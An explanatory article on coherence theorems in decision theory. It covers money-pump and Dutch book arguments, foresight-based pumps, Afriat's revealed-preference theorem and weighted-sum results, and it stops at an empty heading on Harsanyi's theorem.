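# Coherence theorems: how avoiding self-defeating choices implies consistent preferences and beliefs

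## What a coherence theorem claims

A coherence theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires should guide choice. It shows that any agent that avoids a particular self-defeating pattern of choice chooses as though it had a particular consistency property. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company or a machine. In an example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, a traveller prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. Each taxi ride looks like an improvement, but after three rides the traveller is back in San Francisco, having paid three fares. A traveller who minds wasting fares needs to rank the cities in some order, though it doesn't matter which.

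Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, stated the general form in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017, reposted 2019), a tutorial for the explanatory website Arbital: if you are "not shooting yourself in the foot in sense X", then "we can view you as having coherence property Y". Depending on the theorem, X may be paying to go round in a circle or accepting bets that lose whatever happens, and Y may be a consistent ranking or degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. Arbital's reference entry, *Coherence theorems*, uses X for the consistency and Y for the penalty: an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be "viewable as consistent in way X, or else penalty Y happens". Yudkowsky thinks the theorems all point to a single structure, expected utility, while some critics deny that any such theorems exist. In a footnote, he describes his own demonstrations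 as "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

### Preferences, lotteries and utilities

An agent prefers one option to another if it takes the first to be more desirable or more worthy of choice. It is indifferent between them if it ranks them exactly equal. An outcome is whatever the agent ends up with, such as a week in Cardiff. A lottery is an option that yields given outcomes with given probabilities, such as a coin toss between a week in Cardiff and a week in Amsterdam.

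Two conditions on preferences recur. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Transitivity requires that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z; Omohundro's traveller violates this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that how demanding completeness is depends on what a preference is. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, completeness is almost automatic, since an agent faced with two options has to do something. If a preference is a judgement about which option is better, the agent may have no such judgement. The entry's example is a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. Most philosophers take the second view, which makes completeness a substantive assumption.

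One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect or circumstance that counts, and better in at least one. It strictly dominates if it is better in all of them. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. A ticket that pays $10 for rain and $1 for a dry day dominates the first ticket, and one that pays $11 for rain and $1 for a dry day strictly dominates the first. These comparisons don't depend on the chance of rain or on how much the agent cares about a dollar, so long as the agent prefers more dollars to fewer. Coherence theorems rely heavily on domination because objecting to a choice on these grounds assumes very little about the chooser.

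A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. If the numbers represent only a ranking, their averages are meaningless. For example, a fifty-fifty lottery between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while one between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the second lottery now has the higher average, 5.

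To get numbers that one can sensibly average, Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries as a measuring instrument. Say that you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam the number 0 and Cardiff the number 1, and find the chance of Cardiff (with Amsterdam otherwise) that would leave you indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok gets

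1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

The sum on the left is the lottery's expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome times its probability, added up. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, much as they are for temperature. If you had started with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have come out at 4, and the two scales would have described the same preferences. According to the version of expected utility theory that Gustafsson (2022) sets out to defend in *Money-Pump Arguments*, there is a utility function such that a rational agent finds lottery X at least as good as lottery Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as large as Y's.

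### What an as-if description commits one to

The word "view" in Yudkowsky's formula matters because a coherence theorem gives an as-if description of the agent. The description uses numbers that fit the agent's choices, but the theorem doesn't show whether the agent computes anything like them. Yudkowsky gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as his budget allows. Suppose Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 a life, refuses every option above $600,000, and never meets one in between. A price of $510,000 a life fits his choices perfectly, and so does $590,000. Robert may find it repugnant to put a price on a life and may never have thought of a figure.

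The description still rules out some choices. If Robert had spent $700,000 to save one life but refused to spend $400,000 to save another, no single price per life would fit his choices. He could have saved the second person instead of the first, which would have saved the same number of lives for $300,000 less.

Philosophers disagree about how much these numbers tell us about an agent's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concedes that an agent's preferences might satisfy every axiom and yet be quite disconnected from her actual beliefs and desires, and that a different formula might match her psychology better. It nonetheless suggests that expected utility is the best explanation of such preferences. Meacham and Weisberg's *Rejecting Representationalism* argues that theorems of this sort can neither tell us what degrees of belief and utilities are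 nor justify the rule of maximising expected utility. They seem to be right that the theorems alone don't settle the psychological question, because a proof that some fitting numbers exist can't establish that the agent uses them. An argument from best explanation would need other evidence, for instance about how the agent deliberates.

The theorems also don't determine what an agent should want. Three cities can be strictly ranked in six ways, all equally coherent, and allowing ties adds more. Robert could value one ten-year-old as highly as five seventy-year-olds without inconsistency. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, compared their project with Kant's because they too hoped to state conditions of rationality in purely formal terms, but they denied that such conditions imply any particular evaluation. Even the penalty depends on the agent's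 values. Paying for nothing is a failure only for someone who would rather have kept the money, and Gustafsson says that an agent with no preference for more money does nothing irrational by losing it freely.

### Dominance theorems, representation theorems and money pumps

People call results with quite different purposes "coherence theorems," and a fair amount of the disagreement about them comes from treating them as the same.

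A dominance theorem, in its ideal form, states that a way of choosing is undominated exactly when certain numbers describe it. A major example is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which concerns an agent that already has utilities for outcomes and must decide in advance how to act on each observation it might make. In Arbital's summary, every undominated policy of this kind can be viewed as starting from probabilities over the possible worlds and revising them by Bayes's rule as evidence comes in. The Dutch book theorem is also a dominance theorem. If an agent's betting prices break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices is a sure loss, meaning that it loses in every possible circumstance, so declining all the bets would have been strictly better.

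A representation theorem shows that preferences satisfy certain axioms exactly when certain numbers describe them. In the simplest one, a utility function that reproduces the agent's ranking of a finite set of options exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem adds two axioms for lotteries. Independence requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery. Continuity requires, roughly, that no outcome be so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. Expected utility can describe preferences exactly when they meet all four conditions. These theorems don't show that an agent who breaks an axiom suffers any penalty, such as losing money, so a defender of the axioms needs a separate argument for what is wrong with breaking them.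 Arbital counts such results as a second class of coherence theorems, though this stretches its own opening definition.

A money-pump argument is one attempt at an answer. A money pump is a series of offers, known in advance, in which an agent's preferences lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free. As Gustafsson defines it, a money-pump argument for a requirement of rationality shows that an agent who violates the requirement but is otherwise rational would pay in this way in some possible situation. To spell out "otherwise rational", Gustafsson assumes, among other things, that an agent who prefers one option to another would give up at least some small amount to get it, and that what it is rational to choose at any stage depends only on what can still happen from then on. Someone who rejects one of these assumptions can reject the conclusion without disputing the arithmetic.

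In the larger case for expected utility, money pumps are supposed to show that rationality requires each axiom, and the representation theorem then turns the axioms into a utility function. Gustafsson's book follows this plan. He says that his argument for completeness uses none of the other axioms, his argument for transitivity uses completeness, and his argument for independence uses both. For continuity, he claims to have only something close to a money-pump argument. So if the argument for completeness failed, most of his later case would be weaker.

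Arguments about beliefs split in a similar way. In *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, Christensen (2001) separates two arguments that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, one from representation theorems and one from Dutch books. He also points out that both arguments depend on a connection between what an agent believes and what it prefers, which neither theorem contains.

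### Does coherence protect?

"Incoherence brings a loss" and "coherence protects from loss" are different claims, and neither follows from the other. Yudkowsky blurs them in the conclusion of his tutorial. He writes that if an agent isn't defeating itself, its behaviour has a certain shape, and "conversely", if the behaviour lacks that shape, the agent must be defeating itself. These two statements are logically equivalent. The actual converse would be that behaviour with the right shape is never self-defeating, and that needs its own proof.

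The gap matters because a penalty that fell on everyone would be no reason to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* makes this point about bets: the threat of a sure loss speaks for obeying the laws of probability only if obeying them offers a way out. Suppose an agent regards 60 cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also of a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. It will buy the pair for $1.20 and collect exactly $1, whatever the weather. Now lower the second price to 40 cents, so that the two add up to $1 as probability requires. Let the agent buy x rain tickets and y dry tickets, with negative numbers standing for sales. Its net gain in dollars is

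0.4 × (x − y) if it rains, and −0.6 × (x − y) if it stays dry.

No choice of x and y makes both of these negative. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* indicates that the general proof uses expected values. Each bet has an expected value of zero by the agent's own probabilities, so any finite set of such bets does too. A set that lost in every circumstance would have a negative expected value, so no such set exists. R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently published proofs of this converse in 1955.

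Coherent prices rule out only a sure loss from a finite set of bets at those prices. An agent with coherent prices can still hold silly beliefs and go broke on a single bad bet. Even an agent with incoherent prices suffers the "sure loss" only if somebody offers the bets and the agent takes them, which may never happen.

For some other coherence theorems, the converse claim that expected utility maximisers avoid self-defeating choices can need extra care. An agent that gives some possible world a probability of zero can maximise expected utility and still choose a dominated option, because outcomes in that world don't affect its expected utility. With money pumps, the worry is that even an expected utility maximiser might accept every offer in an endless series of ever better ones, despite a penalty for accepting them all. Gustafsson argues that foresight would prevent this.

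### From Ramsey's aside to a family of theorems

The oldest of these results appears in Ramsey's "Truth and Probability", written in 1926 and published posthumously in 1931, which mentions in passing that a bettor could make a sure profit from anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability. Bruno de Finetti, who in 1937 identified degrees of belief with betting prices, introduced the terms "incoherent" for people open to a sure loss and "coherent" for everyone else. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* gave axioms for lotteries with given probabilities, and in the same decade Wald worked on policies for acting on data. In 1954 Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities together from preferences alone. The first money pump came a year later, when Davidson and colleagues described Mr. S., who ranks three academic posts in a circle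 and keeps paying his department head to exchange one for the next. They credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. Gustafsson doubts that they meant the story to be about exploitation; on his reading, they wanted to show that Mr. S. would regret whichever post he chose. The term "money pump" dates only from 1965. The use of "coherence theorems" for all these results is much more recent, and Arbital's entry and Yudkowsky's tutorial did much to spread it.

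## Circular preferences and the money pump

Suppose a customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. In Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, this customer is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza when the offers begin:

1. She can have pineapple instead of mushroom for one cent, and she pays.
2. Before the pineapple slice arrives, she can have onion instead for free, and she accepts.
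3. She can then have mushroom instead of onion, also for free, and she accepts again.

She now has the mushroom slice she started with and is a cent poorer. Refusing every offer would have left her with the same slice and the cent, so refusing dominates what she did.

Preferences like these can have ordinary causes. Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. But he can taste the difference between one lump and three, and he likes the sweeter cup better. So he prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), discusses people who take a short cut across a lawn. Each extra crossing saves time and does no visible damage, so one more always seems worthwhile, but after enough of them the lawn looks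 so bad that no crossings at all would have been better. Cycles can also arise when someone compares options on several criteria and prefers whichever wins on most of them. Each comparison in these cases is reasonable on its own, so we need an argument to show that anything is wrong with the whole set.

### Numbers for preferences without cycles

No scores for the three pizzas could always give the preferred one the higher number. Onion would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple than mushroom, and mushroom than onion, so onion's number would have to be higher than itself. With finitely many options, cycles are the only thing that can go wrong in this way. A cycle is a chain in which the agent prefers x₁ to x₂, x₂ to x₃ and so on up to xₙ, and also prefers xₙ to x₁. The exact theorem, for an agent's strict preferences over any finite set of options, is this:

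> The preferences contain no cycle if and only if there is a function u that gives every option a number, such that u(x) > u(y) whenever the agent prefers x to y.

Half of the proof is the pizza argument again, since numbers can't fall at every step and still return to where they started. For the other half, suppose there are no cycles. Then there must be some option to which the agent prefers no other. Otherwise you could start anywhere and keep moving to a preferred option forever. With finitely many options, you would eventually return to one you had already visited, which would make a cycle.

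With n options, you can start with one to which the agent prefers no other, give it the number n, and remove it. The remaining options still contain no cycle, so among them there is again an option to which the agent prefers no other. You give that one n − 1, remove it, and continue until none are left. If the agent prefers x to y, you can't remove y while x is still there, so x is removed earlier and gets the higher number.

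Having no cycles is a much weaker condition than having a complete ranking. The function u has to match the agent's preferences, but it can also rank options that the agent doesn't. Suppose the customer prefers pineapple to mushroom and has no preference between onion and either of them. Scores of 3 for pineapple, 2 for mushroom and 1 for onion would fit, but so would 3 for onion, 2 for pineapple and 1 for mushroom. Preferences without cycles needn't even be transitive, because she could prefer onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom but have no preference between onion and mushroom.

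A money pump against cyclic preferences therefore gives an agent no reason to rank every pair of options. Whether an agent can be exploited because it leaves some options unranked is a separate question. Gustafsson's argument against cycles doesn't assume completeness, so it could still succeed even if his argument for completeness failed.

### How foresight stops the simple pump

The simple pump relies on Gustafsson's assumption that the customer will pay at least a little for a slice she prefers. He notes that this may fail for agents who care only about things that come in indivisible units, such as whole cents, because even the smallest payment might be too much. Gustafsson suggests asking such an agent to accept a small chance of losing a unit instead. The exploiter then gets paid only some of the time, but still risks nothing.

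The customer's preferences also have to stay the same throughout, and she has to judge each offer without considering what the seller will offer next.

There are three standard ways to make a series of choices. A naive chooser does what looks best now, without predicting what it will do later. A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and takes them into account. A resolute chooser settles on a plan and keeps to it, even when it would have chosen differently without the plan.

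Gustafsson calls an agent "myopic" if it considers only the current offer, and "naive" if it considers everything it could end up with and aims for something it likes, without asking whether it will still want to stop there. A naive customer might set out to get the onion slice, intending to refuse the final swap. But once she has onion, she prefers mushroom and takes the swap. So she loses her cent whether she is myopic or naive.

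A sophisticated customer does better. Here are her choices as a decision tree:

```
Pay 1¢ to swap mushroom for pineapple?
├─ no:  mushroom
└─ yes: Swap pineapple for onion?
        ├─ no:  pineapple, less 1¢
        └─ yes: Swap onion for mushroom?
                ├─ no:  onion, less 1¢
                └─ yes: mushroom, less 1¢
```

She reasons backwards from the last choice, which is called backward induction. If she had onion, she would swap it for mushroom. Accepting onion would therefore leave her with mushroom, and she prefers pineapple to mushroom, so she would refuse the onion and keep the pineapple. So paying a cent now will get her pineapple, which she prefers to mushroom even at that price. She pays, and stops trading once she has pineapple. Her preferences are still circular, but she hasn't paid for something she could have kept for free.

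Rabinowicz shows that this works for pumps of any length that end at the first refusal. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts where accepting the first trade will lead, so it accepts only if it prefers that result to what it already has.

The philosopher Frederic Schick had made the same objection less formally in *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986). Someone who sees the whole series of trades coming can refuse to deal, and "need not act as if he wore blinders". Gustafsson and Rabinowicz both accept that a pump would prove nothing if the seller kept the plan secret, because a well-informed seller can take advantage of a perfectly rational buyer who knows less. Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that a sophisticated chooser could always avoid being pumped.

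### Pumps that catch a sophisticated agent

In 1997 he found a pump that such an agent can't escape. In this one, if the customer refuses an offer, the seller repeats it at the next stage. Suppose there are three stages and each swap costs a cent. The swaps come in the same order as before, so what she ends up with depends only on how many she makes.

| Swaps made | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | mushroom |
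| 1 | pineapple, less 1¢ |
| 2 | onion, less 2¢ |
| 3 | mushroom, less 3¢ |

She prefers each result to the one in the row above it, so at the last stage she will accept whatever swap is offered. She knows this at the middle stage, where accepting therefore means one more swap in total, and she accepts there too. At the first stage, accepting will lead to three swaps and refusing will lead to two. She prefers mushroom less three cents to onion less two cents, so she accepts, and ends up with the slice she started with and three cents less. Foresight doesn't prevent this, because refusing a swap no longer ends the series. Rabinowicz's proof covers any number of stages.

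This reasoning has a well-known difficulty. Backward induction implies that refusing the first swap would be irrational, yet the customer has to predict what she would do after refusing it, and it is unclear why she should trust herself to choose rationally after a mistake. Suppose she expects that if she accepted the first swap, she would stubbornly refuse the others and end up with pineapple, but if she refused it, she would accept the other two and end up with onion. She prefers onion, so she refuses the first swap and escapes the pump. Her expectations are consistent because she expects to refuse stubbornly only after accepting the first swap, which would already be a mistake.

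*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) introduces the Upfront Money Pump to get round this. The customer again starts with mushroom, but this time the series of offers ends as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer, in order | If she accepts | If she refuses, she will end up with |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 1¢ and keep the mushroom slice | mushroom, less 1¢ | onion |
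| Swap mushroom for onion | onion | pineapple |
| Swap mushroom for pineapple | pineapple | mushroom |

The table is easiest to read from the bottom. Given the chance, she would swap mushroom for pineapple. So when the seller offers onion, she is choosing between onion and pineapple, and would take the onion. When he asks for a cent at the start, she is therefore choosing between onion and mushroom less a cent, so she pays the cent to keep a slice she already had.

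This argument assumes only that she stays rational, and trusts herself to stay rational, so long as she has made no irrational choice. Suppose it were rational to refuse to pay the cent. She would then still be rational when offered onion. If it were rational to refuse that too, she would go on to take pineapple. But she prefers onion to pineapple, so refusing the onion can't be rational, and she would take it. Since she prefers mushroom less a cent to onion, refusing to pay can't be rational either.

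*A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) describes a forerunner of this pump in which the agent passes up a free gain but pays nothing. The upfront version replaces the missed gain with a payment. If a one-cent difference never affects the customer's preferences, however much she is already paying, a version with about a hundred million offers takes just over a million dollars from her.

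The philosopher Tom Dougherty designed a pump that avoids backward induction, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe in an appendix. Suppose the customer starts with one slice of each kind of pizza. She can swap a mushroom slice for a pineapple one, a pineapple slice for an onion one, and an onion slice plus a cent for a mushroom one. Each swap looks like an improvement whatever she does about the others, but if she makes them all, she has the same three slices and a cent less. This pump needs some extra assumptions, namely that the goods come in units, that a second onion slice is as attractive as the first, and that accepting one offer doesn't affect how she responds to the next.

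Gustafsson accepts that paying the cent in the upfront pump was sensible, since she would otherwise have ended up with onion. He blames her circular preferences, which are why she can't rely on herself to refuse all the offers.

### Keeping to a plan

A resolute customer would decide to refuse every offer, stick to that plan, and go home with her slice and her cent. Edward McClennen, the best-known defender of resolute choice, thought that adopting a plan changes how an agent later evaluates its options, so that it no longer wants to deviate. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if at least one option is still worth choosing when all of them are available, and vicious if none is. He adds that a resolute agent can escape the pump when its cycle is benign, but that a vicious cycle leaves it with no plan worth adopting.

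Gustafsson considers a customer who planned to keep her mushroom slice and is then offered pineapple. If she still prefers pineapple, all things considered, then sticking to the plan means choosing against her own preference, which he thinks is irrational. If the plan has changed her preference, she has avoided the money pump by giving up her circular preferences, as the argument implies she should.

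Third, she might care about the plan itself, and prefer keeping mushroom as planned to getting pineapple by breaking her resolution. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about a past plan for its own sake. For similar reasons, he thinks it is irrational to value not being pumped for its own sake, since once the chance to keep the slice for free has gone, it is a sunk cost.

He admits that this reply goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality, because it restricts what an agent may care about. But he needs some restriction, because if agents could distinguish outcomes as finely as they liked, no series of choices would count against their preferences. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* objects that someone who pays repeatedly to move round a circle of cities may value the route more than the place where it ends. If the traveller does, the objection seems right, but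 it isn't a defence of cyclic preferences. His preferences were never cyclic, because the description "being in San Francisco" left out something that mattered to him.

The post's other, more serious objection is to Gustafsson's assumption that the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still happen from then on. Without that assumption, a resolute customer could keep genuinely cyclic preferences, refuse the pineapple and never pay.

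Rabinowicz accepts that cyclic preferences are exploitable but denies that this alone makes them irrational. He argues that an attitude can be well grounded even when having it leaves the agent worse off. He compares the agent to a couple with shared money. Suppose the wife prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom and mushroom to onion, while the husband prefers onion to pineapple. If they start with a mushroom slice, a seller can trade the wife pineapple for mushroom, the husband onion for pineapple, and the wife mushroom for onion, charging for each trade. Neither has cyclic preferences, and each decision is reasonable. Rabinowicz thinks one person at different times can be like this couple. Self-control is good to have, but a person can lack it and still choose rationally at each moment.

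The comparison is imperfect, since the husband and wife disagree, whereas the pizza customer has the same preferences all along. Gustafsson's view is much stricter. He holds that if preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in at least one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, even if nobody ever makes the offers. When the two wrote together, they left the question open.

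### Cycles in shopping data

Economists have looked for the same kind of cycle in what people buy. Suppose bread costs $1 and cheese $2, and a shopper buys one loaf and three cheeses for $7. The next week the prices are swapped, and he buys three loaves and one cheese, again for $7. Each week he could have bought the other week's basket for only $5. If he always wants a little more of something, his purchases imply that he prefers each basket to the other, which is a cycle.

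The counterpart of the finite theorem for data like these is due to the economist Sydney Afriat, who published it in 1967. Take a finite list of observations, each consisting of positive prices pᵗ and the basket xᵗ that the shopper bought at them, and write pᵗ·x for what basket x would cost at those prices. The following three conditions are equivalent:

- There is no cycle of observations in which each basket cost at least as much as the next one would have cost at the same prices, and at least one basket cost strictly more.
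- There are numbers Uₜ and λₜ, with every λₜ positive, such that Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) for every pair of observations s and t.
- Some continuous, concave and increasing utility function makes each basket the best the shopper could have bought with the money he spent.

In the inequalities, Uₜ is the utility of the basket bought at time t, and λₜ is roughly the utility an extra dollar would have given the shopper then. "Concave" means, roughly, that each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the last. The theorem has to exclude functions that assign every basket the same utility, because those would fit any purchases.

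Afriat's condition is all or nothing, so a shopper fails it whether the cycle involves a cent or half his budget. Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure how bad a failure is by asking how much money a trader could make from it. In the example, the trader buys the basket that the shopper turns down each week for $5 and sells him the one he wants for $7. Over the two weeks the goods cancel out and the trader is $4 ahead. The money pump index is this profit divided by the shopper's total spending in the cycle, which here is 4/14, or about 29%. For a longer cycle it is

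[p¹·(x¹ − x²) + p²·(x² − x³) + … + pⁿ·(xⁿ − x¹)] / [p¹·x¹ + p²·x² + … + pⁿ·xⁿ].

Echenique, Lee and Shum applied the index to supermarket scanner records of households' food purchases. The number of possible cycles grows very quickly with the number of observations, so they concentrated on short cycles. Many households had at least one, but the index was usually small. Once they allowed for errors in the recorded data, violations that small weren't enough to reject the hypothesis that the households were maximising a utility function.

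The households didn't actually lose the money the index measures, since no such trader was there to take it. A household's receipts can also contain a cycle even if nobody in it had cyclic preferences. Tastes can change over time, and its members may take turns shopping, so a couple like Rabinowicz's could produce the same pattern.

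## Waste in trading goods and consistent exchange rates

An agent can waste what it has without any cycle in its preferences, simply by trading at rates that don't fit together. In Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Alice makes three trades:

| Trade | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 8 | 1 |
| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
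| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

She ends up with one orange, as before, and three fewer apples. As long as she has some use for apples, refusing every trade dominates what she did, however much she likes oranges.

No single exchange rate explains her trades. Suppose an orange is worth r apples to her. Giving 8 apples for 2 oranges makes sense only if r is at least 4, but selling an orange for 2 apples makes sense only if r is at most 2. Refusing all three trades would fit any rate from 3 to 4.

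The same test works with more kinds of fruit. If an orange is worth 2 apples, a plum half an apple and a strawberry a tenth of an apple, Alice should give 4 strawberries for a plum but refuse to give 40 strawberries for an orange and an apple. Once everything has a value in apples, you can replace apples with an abstract unit called utility.

As with a money pump, this counts against Alice only if she knew which offers were coming. If she bought the oranges expecting to sell them for five apples each, she was unlucky rather than incoherent.

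### One price per life

Robert, the hospital administrator, has a budget of $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. He could spend $100,000 on a dialysis machine that will save three lives, $1 million on a liver transplant that will save a boy called Johnny, or $10,000 on hygiene training for nurses that will save an expected hundred lives. These options cost about $33,000, $1 million and $100 per life. The transplant case comes from a psychology experiment published in 2000, in which most subjects were angry with Robert for even considering the question. But in the theorem, Robert values money only because he could use it to save lives elsewhere.

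Suppose that he can fund any fraction of each option, with proportional results, and that no reallocation of his budget would save more lives. Then no option he funds, even in part, costs more per life saved than an option he hasn't fully funded. If one did, he could save more lives by moving some money from the more expensive option to the cheaper one. So there is a price per life below which he fully funds every option and above which he funds none.

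### Weights for several goods

Now suppose that Robert cares about two age groups and doesn't regard a life in one as equal to a life in the other. The result of a budget is then a pair of numbers, (a, b), for the lives saved in the younger and older groups. A set of such results is convex if, for any two results in it, it also contains everything on the straight line between them. For any number of goods, the theorem is:

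> If the attainable results form a convex set, then a result is not strictly dominated if and only if it maximises some weighted sum of the goods, with no weight negative and at least one positive.

An undominated result is not strictly dominated, so every undominated result maximises some weighted sum. *Supportedness in Multiobjective optimization* (2025) gives a slightly more general condition, which requires only that the set become convex once you add every result that is no better than an attainable one.

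A result that maximises a weighted sum of the goods cannot be strictly dominated, because a result that was better in every good would have a higher weighted sum. This half of the proof doesn't need convexity. The other half uses the separating hyperplane theorem: two convex sets that do not overlap can be divided by a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a "hyperplane" in higher dimensions.

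A graph can show Alice's options, with apples on the horizontal axis and oranges on the vertical axis. Suppose she knows about all three offers and can accept any fraction of each. Her best attainable combinations lie on two line segments, one from (11, 0) to (8, 1) and one from (8, 1) to (0, 3). She can reach (11, 0) by selling her orange for three apples, and (0, 3) by trading all her apples for oranges. If she can also throw fruit away, she can reach every combination below these segments too, and the whole region is convex. The (5, 1) she ended up with is well inside this region.

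Her starting point, (8, 1), is at the corner where the two edges meet. Shade everything above and to the right of it. The shaded area contains every combination with more of both fruits, and none of them is attainable. The shaded area is convex as well, so a straight line separates it from the attainable region. The line has to pass through (8, 1), where the two areas touch. It can't slope upwards, because it would then cut through the shaded area. So it slopes downwards, or else is horizontal or vertical, and its slope gives the weights. One line that works is

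apples + 3.5 × oranges = 11.5.

By this measure, (8, 1) scores 11.5, while (11, 0) scores 11, (0, 3) scores 10.5 and (5, 1) scores 8.5. Other lines fit through the same corner, so any rate from 3 to 4 explains refusing to trade. If the edge were a smooth curve, only one rate would fit at each point.

In *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, Nau (2025) calls the separating hyperplane theorem "where the numbers come from" and uses it to derive both probabilities and utilities. When there are finitely many goods and trades, one can compute the weights using linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints.

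### When the attainable results are not convex

Suppose that Robert can achieve only three results: (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). None of them dominates another, but no fixed weights give (4, 4) the highest score. With weights v and w, it scores 4v + 4w. The two extremes score 10v and 10w, which average 5v + 5w, so at least one of them beats (4, 4). On a graph, (4, 4) lies below the straight line between the extremes.

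If Robert chooses (4, 4), he could save more people in one group only by saving fewer in the other, even though no consistent relative values fit his spending. This contradicts Yudkowsky's claim that such spending must pointlessly discard lives. Yudkowsky says that his argument for a single price per life needs options that are "small enough or granular enough", and the claim about age groups needs a similar condition.

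If Robert can split his budget evenly between the two extreme programmes, and each then saves half as many people, he gets (5, 5), which strictly dominates (4, 4). Allowing splits in any proportion removes the dent, so the theorem holds again. Under equal weights, (5, 5) now has the highest total, tied with every other point on the line between the extremes.

A coin toss between the extremes also averages (5, 5), but it always leaves one group with nobody saved. The toss is better than (4, 4) if Robert cares only about the expected number of lives saved in each group, but he can reasonably turn it down if he especially wants to avoid abandoning a whole group.

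A non-linear utility function can represent that concern. If the utility of a result is the smaller of its two numbers, (4, 4) gets 4 and both extremes get 0. The coin toss also has an expected utility of 0, so an expected utility maximiser would choose (4, 4) over the toss. The dent is therefore compatible with a utility function, though not with a constant exchange rate between the two groups.

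Some function of this kind fits any undominated result in which every amount is positive. One such function divides each amount in an attainable result by the corresponding amount in the chosen result, and takes the smallest ratio as the utility. The chosen result has a utility of exactly 1. Any other attainable result with a utility of 1 or more would have at least as much of every good, and so would dominate the chosen one. Because such a function always exists, finding one that fits a single undominated choice tells us very little about the agent. We learn more by testing whether the same function fits several choices, as Afriat's theorem lets us do with shopping data.

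Dents are also a problem for people who design optimisation methods, because they want to find results like (4, 4). Neussel and Stein (2026) discuss a method that takes the best available amount of each good as an ideal point and looks for the attainable result closest to it. In Robert's case the ideal point is (10, 10). The straight-line distance to it is about 8.5 from (4, 4) and 10 from either extreme, so the method chooses (4, 4). By adjusting the weights and the way of measuring distance, the method can get as close as you like to any undominated result, though it can't always reach one exactly.

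### Indivisible projects and zero weights

Indivisible projects can spoil even a single price per life. Suppose Robert has $10 million and three projects that he must fund completely or not at all:

| Project | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 million | 12 | $500,000 |
| B | $5 million | 9 | about $556,000 |
| C | $5 million | 9 | about $556,000 |

He can't afford A with either B or C, so he does best to fund B and C, which together save 18 people. He therefore rejects the project with the lowest cost per life and funds two that cost more per life. No rule of funding everything below some price per life and nothing above it fits his choice, although he has wasted nothing.

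In Yudkowsky's own example, Robert has $4 million left at the end and can't pay $5 million to save 15 people, so he might pay $4 million to save 8. These exceptions matter less when each project is a small part of the budget. If Robert funds projects starting with the lowest cost per life until he can't afford the next one, he falls short of the best possible total by less than the number of lives that next project would have saved.

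Weights of zero cause a different problem. Suppose Robert can choose between (10, 0) and (10, 3), and gives the older group zero weight. Both results score 10, so he could maximise his weighted sum by choosing (10, 0), even though (10, 3) dominates it. Positive weights on every good prevent this.

But even when the attainable set is convex, some undominated results do not maximize any weighted sum with positive weights on both groups. Suppose Robert can reach any result for which a² + b² is at most 100, which is a quarter of a disc. The result (10, 0) is undominated because no other attainable result saves ten younger people. Saving one older person would reduce the younger group's total from 10 to about 9.95, and saving a tenth of a life on average would reduce it by only about 0.0005. However small a positive weight Robert gave the older group, a small enough move along the curve would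 raise his weighted sum. The only weights that fit his choice of (10, 0) therefore give the older group zero, even if he cares about that group and would use it to break ties.

This can't happen if the set of attainable results is convex and bounded by finitely many flat sides, as Alice's is. Every undominated result then maximises a weighted sum whose weights are all positive.

### Harsanyi's theorem about groups

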